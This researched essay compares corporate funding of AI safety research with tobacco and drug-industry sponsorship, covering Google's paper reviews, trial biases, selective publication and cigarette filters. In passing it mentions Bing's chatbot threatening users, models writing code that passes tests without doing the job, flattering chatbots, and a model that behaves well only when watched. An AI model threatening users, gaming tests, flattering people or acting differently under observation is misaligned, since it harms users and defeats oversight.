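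Ochigame distinguishes between no legal regulation, moderate rules that require technical adjustments, and rules that restrict or ban a technology. Companies can accept voluntary principles or moderate rules, but they lose a market under a ban. In 2019 San Francisco and several other cities banned local government from using facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied elsewhere for milder laws that would require tests for bias. Research on making facial recognition fairer fits the milder approach. Even good research of this kind can make a ban seem unnecessary, because it treats the problem as one that engineers can fix.

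The main example is a California bill to end cash bail, which would have expanded the use of algorithms to help decide whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded from their research that courts should not use such tools. In late 2018 the Partnership on AI drafted a statement for the state's judicial council, setting minimum requirements for using them responsibly. The colleagues objected that the statement treated a question of principle as a technical one, and that MIT's membership made it look more independent than it was. Ito partly agreed, complaining in a private message to a hedge fund executive that the partnership would "water down stuff we try to say".

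In response to the criticism, the partnership added to the final version that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this a meek concession and says it was easy to make because none of the partnership's major companies sold risk-scoring tools. That also makes the bail case a poor match for tobacco, since cigarette makers were defending a product they sold. Ochigame's broader explanation, that the companies wanted to make technical adjustment the normal answer to objections to AI, may be right, but the bail case alone doesn't establish it.

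The funding is also less direct than the word "sponsorship" suggests. Ito helped distribute a $27 million fund for AI ethics, most of it philanthropic money from two technology investors: Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on Microsoft's board. (Omidyar also funds The Intercept, which discloses this in the article.) Ochigame doesn't accuse the researchers of dishonesty. One of them, the Harvard and Microsoft computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, had long been concerned about discriminatory advertising. In Ochigame's retelling, Microsoft managers encouraged her to work on fairness because the company was building a new advertising system and wanted to avoid regulatory problems. This is industrial selection as the term is used here, because the company supported someone whose interests already suited it and did not need to change her views.

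Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who was the partnership's founding co-chair, did not respond to requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment. The partnership said it was not a lobbying organisation, and its executive director had told Congress that it was a resource for policymakers. Ochigame's emails and first-hand observations are good evidence about one laboratory and one statement. The larger claim, that most well-funded work on "ethical AI" suited the industry's agenda, is based on an informed impression rather than a count of such work.

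### Google's "positive tone" instruction

There is more direct evidence that a company changed the wording of research. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) described a review that Google had introduced that year for its scientists' papers. Researchers were to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects, including face analysis, the categorisation of people by race or political affiliation, and bias in Google's own services. Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked researchers not to present its technology negatively.

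One paper was about recommendation systems, such as the one that chooses videos on YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. A draft had raised concerns that the technology could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version instead said the systems could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and the researchers had removed all references to Google's products.

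The changes to the other two papers were smaller. In one, on understanding foreign languages, the researchers softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate but still said their method involved correcting inaccurate translations. The other showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. After exchanging more than 100 emails with reviewers, its researchers removed a discussion of possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law. Google then published the paper with its main finding intact.

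The reported changes at Google affected how much a reader would learn about the risks and which products and laws the findings applied to, but nobody is reported to have changed a measurement. A public register of experiments, like those used in medicine, would not have caught any of these changes.

Google declined to comment on the report. Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, had responded to the departure of Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethics team, by saying that the company supported AI ethics scholarship and was working to improve its review of papers. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper on the risks of language models, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Reuters could not establish whether her paper had gone through the sensitive topics review, so the two disputes may have had different causes.

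In February 2021 Dean told staff that the review "is and was confusing", according to a recording described in Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). He said he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani said Google needed to be comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research. The company planned to change its procedures before July.

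Abdalla and Abdalla cite the "positive tone" instruction as a parallel to the tobacco lawyers who decided which projects to fund. The parallel holds in that lawyers and public relations staff had a say in what scientists published. But the researchers were Google employees, and their affiliation showed who paid them. The tobacco lawyers' special projects went to outside scientists, and much of their value to the industry came from appearing independent. Google's conduct is therefore good evidence about the company's own research, but weaker evidence about professors with Google grants.

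### Calls for more evidence

The tobacco industry's "holding strategy" was to keep the question of harm open. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that something similar can happen with AI. Politicians, investors and academics have asked governments not to regulate AI strictly until there is better evidence of its risks. In 2024, for example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill and said that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". But companies control much of the evidence, the paper argues. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the faults but never published a report on what had caused them. If a government waits for evidence that only companies can provide, the companies can delay regulation by not providing it.

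They connect this with earlier disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries promoted doubt and then cited it as a reason to wait. They print three calls for caution and invite the reader to guess who made them. The calls came from a doctor who testified to Congress about smoking in 1965, members of Congress who opposed the California bill in 2024, and a scientist who argued against action on climate change in 1990. They also quote S.J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that demanding scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

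The striking similarity in wording proves little by itself, because an honest scientist with thin evidence would also ask for more. The doctor's request in 1965 was unreasonable given what scientists already knew, since the Surgeon General's report on smoking had come out the year before. The best reply to the comparison is that the California bill was largely about catastrophes that had not happened. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton similarly argue that there are no past data for checking estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence, and that governments should not act on speculative numbers.

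Casper and colleagues respond that scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before they detected it, and that the prediction led them to look for it. They also distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report serious incidents. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

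This makes the disagreement narrower than it first appears. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), a statement by seventeen researchers that Casper and colleagues criticise, asks for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy. It also supports incident reporting and asks governments to look into transparency requirements, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gives regulators no definite role. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether process rules burden developers as little as Casper and colleagues claim. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out the most burdensome measures. That is a fair answer for those three companies, but it is weaker evidence about the burden on developers that have made no such promise.

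Casper and colleagues also report that five of the seventeen signatories had ties to for-profit companies that the statement did not disclose, including a vice president of AI research at Meta. A later note acknowledged that several had unlisted affiliations and said that they were giving their personal views, but it did not name the companies. The statement should have disclosed these ties, but they do not refute it. Many people who ask for more evidence have no such ties, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for it as a single camp.

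They overstate the Abdallas' survey when they present it as showing that a large majority of academic computer scientists have received money from Big Tech or worked for it. The survey covered four departments, and the brothers could not classify 119 of the 267 professors on that measure.

### What the Abdallas concede

Abdalla and Abdalla say that their figures cannot be generalised to all academics, because the four universities they studied are elite and elite universities attract a disproportionate share of funding. They stress that they are not questioning anyone's integrity and that most academics are skilled and well-intentioned. They also call the tobacco analogy imperfect and polarising.

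People generally regard technology companies as having done more good than harm, which few would say of cigarette makers. The harm is also harder to establish. A doctor can point to a patient who died of lung cancer, but showing that a recommendation algorithm has damaged a democracy is much harder. The company is often only an intermediary, as when it sells facial recognition to a police force that decides how to use it. Researchers who want to know whether funding has hidden the harms of AI therefore lack the agreed account of harm that historians of tobacco could use to judge funded work.

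When the Abdalla brothers showed early drafts of their paper to computer scientists, many became defensive and insisted that peer review would protect research from its funders. The brothers say they chose the tobacco comparison because it provoked a "negative gut reaction" that made people think harder about conflicts of interest. They could then ask why peer review had not been enough in medicine. This is a reasonable way to start a discussion, but disgust at the tobacco industry is not evidence about another industry. The comparison may also have put some readers off. Mohamed Abdalla told the New Statesman that the response was "very divisive", and academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial".

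The brothers concede one last difference, which is that critical research on AI is nearly impossible unless companies let researchers study systems that the companies protect as trade secrets. Academics who want to do this research must therefore expose themselves to a conflict of interest. The brothers still want anyone who claims to study how these companies' technology affects society to be financially independent, and they think legislation could force the companies to open their systems to academics with no ties to them.

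## The case that drug company sponsorship is the closer comparison

The Abdallas concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that outsiders can hardly study the companies' products without their help. Both points fit drug companies better than cigarette makers. A good medicine saves lives, but it has to be tested before doctors prescribe it, and the company that hopes to sell it usually pays for the testing. Fugh-Berman (2013) reports in *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* that industry paid for 58% of biomedical research in 2007, and the US federal government for 33%. If medical journals refused research funded by drug companies, as some now refuse research funded by tobacco companies, many trials would never happen.

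People who favour this comparison expect company-funded AI safety research to be mostly competent and often useful, and to lean towards the sponsor anyway.

The evidence on sponsorship is also far better in medicine than in tobacco or AI research. Most clinical trial reports name their funders, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains.

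### The size of the tilt

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and four colleagues, is the fullest comparison of sponsored and independent trials. Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and assess them by a fixed method. Lundh and colleagues found 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

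They reported most of their findings as risk ratios. A risk ratio here is the share of sponsored studies that have some feature divided by the share of other studies that have it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
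| Results on harm favour it | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour it | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 60 of every 100 independent trials reach a conclusion that favours the drug, the ratio for conclusions implies that about 80 of every 100 sponsored trials do (the confidence interval runs from 71 to 91). A doctor who read 100 sponsored trials would then find about 20 unfavourable conclusions, half as many as in 100 independent trials.

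This is a serious bias, but much smaller than the one Barnes and Bero found in reviews of passive smoking, where nearly all the authors with ties to the tobacco industry found no harm and few of the others did. The comparison is rough, because review authors have more freedom than investigators reporting a single trial, and the 60 is only an illustration. The difference is still large enough to matter when someone cites "industry bias" as if it were always the same size.

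The figures on harm are much less certain. The confidence interval is compatible with sponsored studies being anywhere from a third less likely to nearly three times as likely to report reassuring results. Lundh and colleagues rated this evidence very low in quality, compared with moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. AI safety research is largely about harm, so the strongest drug evidence, which is about effectiveness, addresses a different kind of question.

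One example suggests that the tilt towards sponsors can be worse when research is about harm. In the early 1990s regulators licensed a group of drugs for treating anaemia in cancer patients, and laboratory studies later tested whether these drugs might also encourage tumours to grow. Fugh-Berman cites an analysis in which 32 of 34 studies by researchers without industry funding found that the drugs set off chemical signals in cells that could promote cancer. None of the ten researchers whom the manufacturers funded or employed reported this. Fifty-seven per cent of the independent researchers, but none of the manufacturers' researchers, concluded that the drugs were linked to a greater potential for cancer. This is one class of drugs and few sponsored studies, but the gap between independent and sponsored findings looks more like the one in passive smoking research than like the Cochrane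 average.

### What quality checks miss

Lundh and colleagues used the standard checklist for medical trials to test whether the overall tilt arises because companies run sloppy trials. An assessor checks whether the investigators assigned patients to treatments at random, whether they could have foreseen the next assignment, whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which drug, how many patients dropped out, and whether the investigators reported every outcome they measured.

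Sponsored trials did no worse than others on any of these points, and they more often kept patients and doctors unaware of which treatment was given (a risk ratio of 1.25). The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias the checklist cannot explain. A peer reviewer who checks for the usual faults may therefore find none, even in a literature that heavily favors one side.

They also wrote that company sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. A company funds a trial when it has good reason to expect the drug to work, so sponsored trials could succeed more often without any bias. Comparing trials by funder cannot rule this out unless the funders have opposite interests in the same result.

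### Rivals testing each other's drugs

Competing drug companies sometimes have such interests. Heres and colleagues (2006) examined trials that directly compared newer schizophrenia drugs, in a paper called *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. They found 42 reports, 33 of them wholly or partly funded by drug companies. In the abstracts of 30 company-funded reports, the researchers replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and hid the doses. Two physicians who did not know who had paid then judged which drug each abstract favoured.

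The sponsor's drug won in 27 of the 30 reports. The proportion was about the same among peer-reviewed reports (19 of 21). When two companies had each paid for trials comparing the same pair of drugs, the trials tended to have opposite results. A company's skill at picking promising drugs cannot explain this, because both companies were testing the same two.

Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern for statins, which lower cholesterol, in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*. Lisa Bero, who led the study, had earlier worked on the passive smoking study and later joined the Cochrane review. Her team examined 192 trials that compared a statin with another drug. The team called the statin the test drug, or the newer statin if both drugs were statins.

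Among the 95 trials that declared industry funding, funding from the test drug's maker was strongly associated with findings that favored that drug. The odds ratio was 20 for favorable results (95% confidence interval 4 to 93) and 35 for favorable conclusions (7 to 168). These ratios compare odds, not percentages. The wide intervals make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but its direction is clear.

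Yet when Bero's team put all the industry-funded trials in one group and the rest in another, they found no significant difference. This is probably because the biases of companies selling competing statins partly cancelled each other out. The other group was also a poor control, because 70 of the 192 trials did not disclose any funding source and some of those may have had company money. Comparing industry-funded research with independent research can therefore miss a strong bias towards each sponsor's own product.

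A study of diabetes drugs, *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones*, found that trials gave less favourable results when a competitor had sponsored them. Results were more favourable when the corresponding author had financial ties to the sponsor.

### Doses and comparisons

Heres and colleagues then read the full reports to see how honest data could favor the sponsor's drug. In many cases, the dose may explain the result. By the mid-1990s, studies had suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses caused more side effects, such as tremor and stiffness, without working any better. Risperidone's maker allowed 2 to 6 milligrams in one of its trials. Competitors consistently used higher doses of it, and several of their trials allowed up to 12 milligrams. Patients on the higher doses could be expected to have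 more side effects, which their doctors would record accurately.

Other trials instead gave too little of the comparison drug. Competitors often capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, which excluded the most effective dose of 20. In several trials of clozapine, which doctors use when other drugs have failed, patients averaged less than 400 milligrams a day, though other research had found that up to 600 or even 900 worked well.

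A sponsor can also choose which patients to enroll. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when some of the newer drugs appeared, so some patients entering a trial might already have tried it without success. Including such patients puts risperidone at a disadvantage, but in most of the reports the investigators did not state whether they had excluded them.

Other trials were designed to show only that a new drug was not much worse than an established one, which usually takes fewer patients than showing that it is better. The investigators have to decide in advance how much worse would be acceptable. In two of the trials, they would have called the new drug equivalent if it achieved just over 60% of its competitor's effect.

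A drug company can sometimes determine a trial's result by choosing what to measure. If its drug is already known to cause little weight gain, it can arrange a trial comparing weight gain with that caused by a drug notorious for it. The result will be true, and doctors may find it useful, but they will learn little that they did not already know. Trials of the same two drugs can therefore favor different drugs without any of them being wrong. One drug may control hallucinations better while the other has milder side effects, and each company may have paid for a trial that measured the outcome on which it expected its own drug to do better.

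Heres and colleagues stress that this part of their work is speculative. The two authors who looked for bias knew who had sponsored each trial, and only repeating a trial at a fairer dose could prove that the dose had changed the result. They considered most of the faults subtle and did not think the sponsors were trying to mislead readers. One remedy they propose is to ask the competitor to suggest the dose of its own drug, since it knows the drug best.

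Although they had found that the sponsor's drug won nine times out of ten, they also found much to admire in the companies' trials. The nine trials without company funding had between 9 and 113 patients in each group, often too few to detect a real difference, while companies could afford large trials, regular audits and careful handling of data. They thought public money was unlikely to pay for all the research that schizophrenia needed. Their assessment illustrates the drug-company view, that company funding can favor the sponsor and still support valuable research.

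### Trials that disappear

A company can also run a fair trial and not publish the results. Researchers usually struggle to measure this selective publication, because nobody outside the company may know that the trial took place. In the United States, however, companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug. They must state beforehand exactly how they will collect and analyse the data, and later submit the results and raw data for the agency's statisticians to check.

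For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for published results from each trial.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Not published |
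|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published report would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them apparently positive (94%). The FDA had seen 74 trials, 38 of them positive (51%).

The 11 trials in the fourth column failed on the main outcome that the investigators had chosen in advance. Each journal article emphasized a different, better result. Nine of the articles left out the original main outcome, and two put it in a less prominent place.

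Antidepressants still worked better than placebo in the complete FDA data. The average benefit was 0.31 standard deviations, a unit often used to compare results across different scales. In the journals it was 0.41, about a third higher. The exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. The journals overstated a benefit that did exist, which is different from the tobacco companies' denial that smoking was harmful.

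Turner's team did not compare sponsored trials with independent ones, so their figures measure only selective publication, which is one part of sponsorship bias. They also could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing papers or journals had rejected them. Other evidence suggests that rejection is often not the main reason papers go unpublished. Fugh-Berman reports that 206 papers from one gastroenterology conference went unpublished, and that the researchers had never submitted 156 of them. She also cites an analysis of 546 drug trials, in which 32% of those with full industry funding were published within two years of completion, compared with 54% of those with government funding.

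Reporting has improved since. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The share of negative trials that journals reported in line with the FDA rose from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. Public registration of trials had become a requirement in the meantime, which may explain some of the improvement, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and large trials may be harder to leave unpublished.

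For one of the four drugs, vilazodone, little seems to have changed. The FDA had records of seven trials, two positive and five negative, and only the two positive ones appeared in journals.

### Conclusions that outrun the results

Even when a study reports all its results, its authors have some freedom in how they interpret them. The last line of the Cochrane table shows that sponsored studies were less likely than others to reach conclusions that matched their results. If 90 of 100 independent studies had conclusions that matched their results, about 75 of 100 sponsored studies would.

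The abstract matters most, since many doctors read nothing else. Heres and colleagues found that the abstract of one of the schizophrenia trials gave full details of a side effect on which the sponsor's drug did significantly better, but mentioned the drug's disadvantages without saying whether they were statistically significant.

Some articles sponsored by drug companies were not written by their named authors. In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion in a settlement with the US government over allegations that included promoting antidepressants for uses the FDA had not approved. According to Fugh-Berman's account of the plea agreement, the company hired contractors to write articles for other people to sign. One article presented the antidepressant Paxil as safe and effective for depressed adolescents, although the study it cited had failed on its main outcomes. This is closer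 to the conduct of the tobacco lawyers than to an innocent choice of emphasis, and anyone who offers drug companies as the milder comparison has to include it.

Industry-sponsored studies can even report smaller benefits than independent ones while drawing more favourable conclusions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined animal experiments and found larger benefits in the independent ones. But 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies had conclusions that favoured the statin, against 21 of the 28 others, though this difference could be due to chance. One plausible explanation for the modest industry results is that a company needs to know whether a drug works before paying for human trials, and an inflated estimate would cost it money. If so, the same company may want accurate data when deciding whether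 to run trials, but flattering conclusions when selling the drug.

### Which questions companies pay for

All these comparisons take the research question as given, but the sponsor has usually influenced that too. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) looked for evidence of this agenda bias in medicine and several other fields. Their paper, *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, is a scoping review, which maps the existing research on a subject.

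Researchers at the University of Sydney, including Bero, identified 36 articles, 19 of which showed that industry tends to favour research on products, processes or activities that companies can market (University of Sydney, 2018). Bero later told a workshop that sponsors' agendas rarely align with public health (National Academies, *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research*, 2023).

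The finding is plausible and the evidence for it is broad, but it is weaker than the evidence on results. The 19 articles do not provide an estimate of how much research has been displaced by sponsors. Companies are also expected to study their own pills. The harm comes when nobody else funds research that won't lead to a product, such as research on diet or exercise as an alternative to a pill, and whether that happens depends on public funders as much as on companies.

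Sponsors' influence over which subjects researchers study may be the part of the drug comparison that fits AI best. It requires only that a sponsor prefer some subjects and have enough money to draw researchers to them, even if there is no agreed measure of success and no results are suppressed. ARM Fund describes this kind of influence when it complains that AI companies neglect the theory of alignment.

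### Recent trials, and one null result

Much of the evidence so far concerns trials from before 2010, and medicine has tightened its rules since. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (2023), Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues examined the 600 most cited trials published in those years. Companies helped fund 409 of them, and 364 of those (89%) reached conclusions that favoured the sponsor's treatment.

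The 89% figure is easy to misuse, partly because any list of the most cited trials will contain many successes. Researchers cite a trial most often when it changes practice, which trials of successful new treatments tend to do. Siena's team also had no matching figure for independent trials. They could only compare trials funded by industry alone, 92% of which favoured the sponsor, with trials funded by industry and other sources, 80% of which did. That difference is what one would expect if sponsorship biased results, but companies may have funded the trials of their most promising drugs without outside money.

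In the study, 59% of the trials had at least one author who worked in industry, but only 4.5% had a first author who did. Company analysts alone analysed the data in 37% of the trials funded only by industry, compared with 4% of the rest. The trials funded only by industry were also more likely to make their full protocol available (92% against 72%). Yet only one of the 303 trials had already made its data available to other researchers. Companies seem to have accepted disclosing what they planned to do but resisted letting outsiders redo the analysis.

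Not every search for sponsorship bias finds it. Mugambi, Musekiwa and colleagues (2013) collected 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria, or with ingredients that feed the bacteria in a baby's gut. Their paper is called *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*. Food companies had supported 40 of the trials, 11 had other funding, and 16 did not say. (A free supply of formula was enough to count as company support.)

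Conclusions favoured the product in 32 of the 40 industry trials (80%) and 7 of the 11 independent ones (64%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The ratio of the two shares is about 1.26, close to the Cochrane figure of 1.34, but with only 11 independent trials, its rough confidence interval is 0.8 to 2.0. The study therefore does not confirm that industry trials of baby formula favour the product more often, but it also cannot rule out a difference as large as the one found for drugs.

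The team did find that funding was significantly associated with antibiotic use and with conclusions about weight gain, but they tested dozens of outcomes, and a few such findings would turn up by chance. Most of the trials found that the additives made no significant difference to most of what they measured, yet 73% reached a positive overall conclusion, and this pattern did not depend on who paid. Independent researchers can overstate weak results too, and anyone who looked only at company-funded trials would have blamed the sponsors for all of the overstatement.

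### Regulators and endpoints

The strongest objection to using drug research as the model for AI is that a regulator reviews the evidence behind the drug literature. A company that wants to sell an antidepressant in the United States has to run trials and show the FDA the failures along with the successes. Turner and colleagues could identify the trials missing from the journals only because the FDA had kept a complete list. The bias mainly affected what doctors read, while the FDA officials who decided whether the drug could be sold had better information.

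AI companies face no equivalent process for new models in the United States. Several publish safety reports when they release a model, but they largely decide which tests to run and which results to include, and outsiders have no full record to compare the reports with. If a company ran ten tests and published six, nobody outside it could find the other four the way Turner found unpublished antidepressant trials. Casper and colleagues criticise Microsoft for staying silent about what went wrong with its Bing chatbot. Microsoft would have found that much harder if it had needed an agency's approval to keep selling the chatbot.

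This does not show that selective publication is worse in AI. A company has a strong reason to bias a drug trial because the result can decide whether it earns billions from a product. Few AI safety papers have such high stakes. The lack of a regulator weakens one motive for bias, but it also weakens the main means of detecting it, and it is unknown which effect matters more.

Drug trials also have agreed endpoints, the outcomes that decide whether a treatment has worked. Investigators can count deaths, strokes or points on a depression scale, and rival companies will usually accept the same measure even when they disagree about the dose. Much AI safety research has no similar agreement. Two teams may both claim to have made a model more honest but define honesty differently, or test it in ways that produce results nobody can combine.

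The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because an agreed endpoint may still be the wrong one. Bero and colleagues found that 189 of 192 statin trials measured only a surrogate, such as blood cholesterol, and not the heart attacks and deaths that statins are meant to prevent. A surrogate can mislead badly, as it did with drugs that steadied the heartbeat but killed patients. An AI model's test score is also a surrogate. Medical researchers can eventually check cholesterol against heart attacks, but there are no recorded cases of the catastrophes that worry many AI safety researchers, so test scores can't be checked against them.

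It is also not always clear which result an AI company would want. A physician can read an abstract about DRUG A and DRUG B and say which one did better, and the sponsor's interest follows from that. Suppose an AI company funds a study that finds its model can deceive users. The finding might embarrass the company or help it sell a fix. It might also support the warnings about powerful AI that, in Kayser-Bril's view, serve the industry politically. Until investigators can say in advance which findings suit the sponsor, they cannot calculate a risk ratio for AI safety research, and using the 1.34 from medicine would mislead readers into thinking someone had.

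The methods of biasing a study carry over more easily than the numbers. A company that compares its model with a competitor's has to choose which version of the competitor's model to test, what settings and instructions to use, and how hard to try to make each model misbehave. These choices resemble the choice of dose in the schizophrenia trials, and a careful reader could look for them in the same way. The competitor could also suggest the settings for its own model, as Heres and colleagues proposed for drugs.

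Competition will not expose every bias, though. Olanzapine's maker had good reason to attack a trial that favored risperidone, a rival drug. But on questions where all the AI companies have the same interest, such as how much outside scrutiny their models need, a rival's study may lean the same way. The biases would then add up, as they did when the cigarette companies funded research together, instead of producing contradictory results.

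## The case that AI safety funding is different

The tobacco and drug comparisons both assume that a company gains when research finds its product safe or effective, and loses when research finds it harmful. People who think AI safety funding is different dispute this. They argue that AI companies profit from finding and fixing the dangers of their models, and that they publish findings that embarrass them. They also argue that the companies' leaders admit the dangers exist and would themselves suffer in any catastrophe.

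### A safe product sells

Suppose a tobacco company had discovered how to make a harmless cigarette. It would have kept smokers who were thinking of quitting and taken many others from its rivals. Its research on the harms of smoking would have helped it improve the product, so it would have wanted that research to be accurate.

AI companies may already have a commercial incentive to fund alignment research. Customers want a model that follows instructions, keeps personal information private and does not cheat by writing code that passes a test without doing the job, and alignment research helps with all three. The incentive is strongest for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, because a business will hesitate to give a system access to its accounts if it might ignore orders.

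Safety research still competes for money with work that makes models cheaper, more capable or more engaging. A chatbot that flatters people may retain more customers than an honest one, and a company running out of cash will put survival first. The usual reply is that companies have already spent so much on performance that further gains there now cost more than gains in alignment. Another is that businesses buying agents care more about reliability than charm. Both points are plausible, but they are claims about the return on research spending, and outsiders do not have the figures to test them.

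A market also rewards only the safety that customers can see. They will notice a model that leaks their data but are less likely to notice one that behaves well only when it is watched, although that fault could matter much more.

The history of tobacco raises a different problem for the argument. Cigarette makers knew a safe product would be valuable, and they spent decades looking for one.

### Filters and low-tar cigarettes

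Tobacco companies' search for a good filter seems to have been sincere at first, according to Harris's *The intractable cigarette 'filter problem'*, a history based mainly on 13 industry documents from 1954 to 1965. The commercial incentive was obvious, as filter cigarettes rose from 1.4% of sales in 1952 to more than 40% by the end of the decade, *Illusion of filtration* reports. Lorillard asked the chemical companies DuPont and Dow for synthetic fibres, and Philip Morris paid a textile institute in Princeton to compare materials. Harris found no direct evidence that executives or researchers in the 1950s seriously doubted they would succeed.

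Lorillard's Kent cigarette had a filter of creped paper and asbestos fibres that removed about 30% of the tar. The Princeton researchers judged it too effective, because smokers found the taste bland and the cigarette hard to draw on. Kent never won more than about 1% of the market. In 1959 Philip Morris's researchers wanted a filter that would hold back at least half of the smoke particles without spoiling the draw, but the best filters made of cellulose acetate, the usual material, stopped only 15% to 30% of the tar.

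Removing only the most dangerous substances was no easier. Philip Morris's head of research, Helmut Wakeham, told colleagues in 1961 that nearly every class of compound in smoke contained carcinogens. Researchers at the Celanese Corporation, whom Lorillard hired in 1965, tested the activated charcoal that armies had used in gas masks and found that it had no significant effect on carbon monoxide levels. By then the designers had understood that the substances that harmed smokers were largely the ones that satisfied them.

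The companies turned to making filters look effective. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, found a way to make the filter change colour during smoking. He thought this would do little or nothing to improve filtration, but smokers took a dark filter as proof that it was working, and he considered the sales advantages obvious. A 1966 Philip Morris market analysis concluded that "the illusion of filtration is as important as the fact of filtration", according to Tobacco Tactics' *Cigarette Filters*.

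Low-tar cigarettes owed much of their success to a flawed test. From 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission measured tar with a machine that took one two-second puff a minute. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke, so the machine recorded less tar. Smokers who wanted their usual nicotine drew harder, and many unknowingly covered the holes with their fingers or lips. In a 1976 memo quoted in *Illusion of filtration*, Brown & Williamson acknowledged that a person who switched to filters got at least as much nicotine and tar as before. Public health bodies at first supported the "light" and "mild" brands.

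Some studies since the 1960s have found less lung cancer among people who smoke filtered cigarettes, but they did not account for other differences between the products, such as how much tobacco each contained. Ventilation holes in the filters may even have increased the risk. In 2014 the US Surgeon General concluded that changes in cigarette design had increased one type of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma, and implicated the ventilated filter (Song, Benowitz and colleagues, 2017, *Cigarette Filter Ventilation and its Relationship to Increasing Rates of Lung Adenocarcinoma*).

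This history shows that tobacco companies had a large commercial interest in safety, which produced real research for about ten years. The research failed because of what smoke is made of, but the companies still had an interest in selling cigarettes that people believed to be safer.

Whether AI companies will do better depends partly on whether they can separate what is dangerous in a model from what customers pay for. They can for some faults, since a model that follows instructions more faithfully is usually both safer and more useful. Other dangers are harder to remove, because the skill that lets a model find weaknesses in a customer's software also lets it find them in a hospital's. A developer can restrict who uses such a skill, but cannot sell it without its potential for harm.

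The smoking machine also shows that a manufacturer who knows exactly how a safety test works can design a product that does well on the test but is no safer in use. An AI company could do this without meaning to, by training a model until it passes a familiar set of questions.

### The cigarette that Liggett did not sell

Liggett & Myers got further than its rivals. In 1954 it began working with the consulting firm Arthur D. Little to find out which substances in smoke caused tumours. The researchers added several hundred materials to tobacco and burned the mixtures. Palladium, a metal, worked best when combined with nitrate. When they painted smoke residue on the skin of mice, the treated tobacco produced up to 100% fewer cancerous tumours than ordinary tobacco.

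The details come from *Secret Attorney-Client Documents Are Evidence of Potential Crimes or Fraud* (1997), a report that the minority party's staff on the congressional Committee on Government Reform and Oversight wrote from Liggett's legal papers. By the end of 1978, Liggett had spent $13 million on the biological testing. Its lawyers accepted that "some major health benefits can be predicted", but its general counsel, Joseph Greer, warned that selling the cigarette could bring ruinous lawsuits because it would imply that Liggett's other brands were dangerous. Liggett never put the cigarette on the market.

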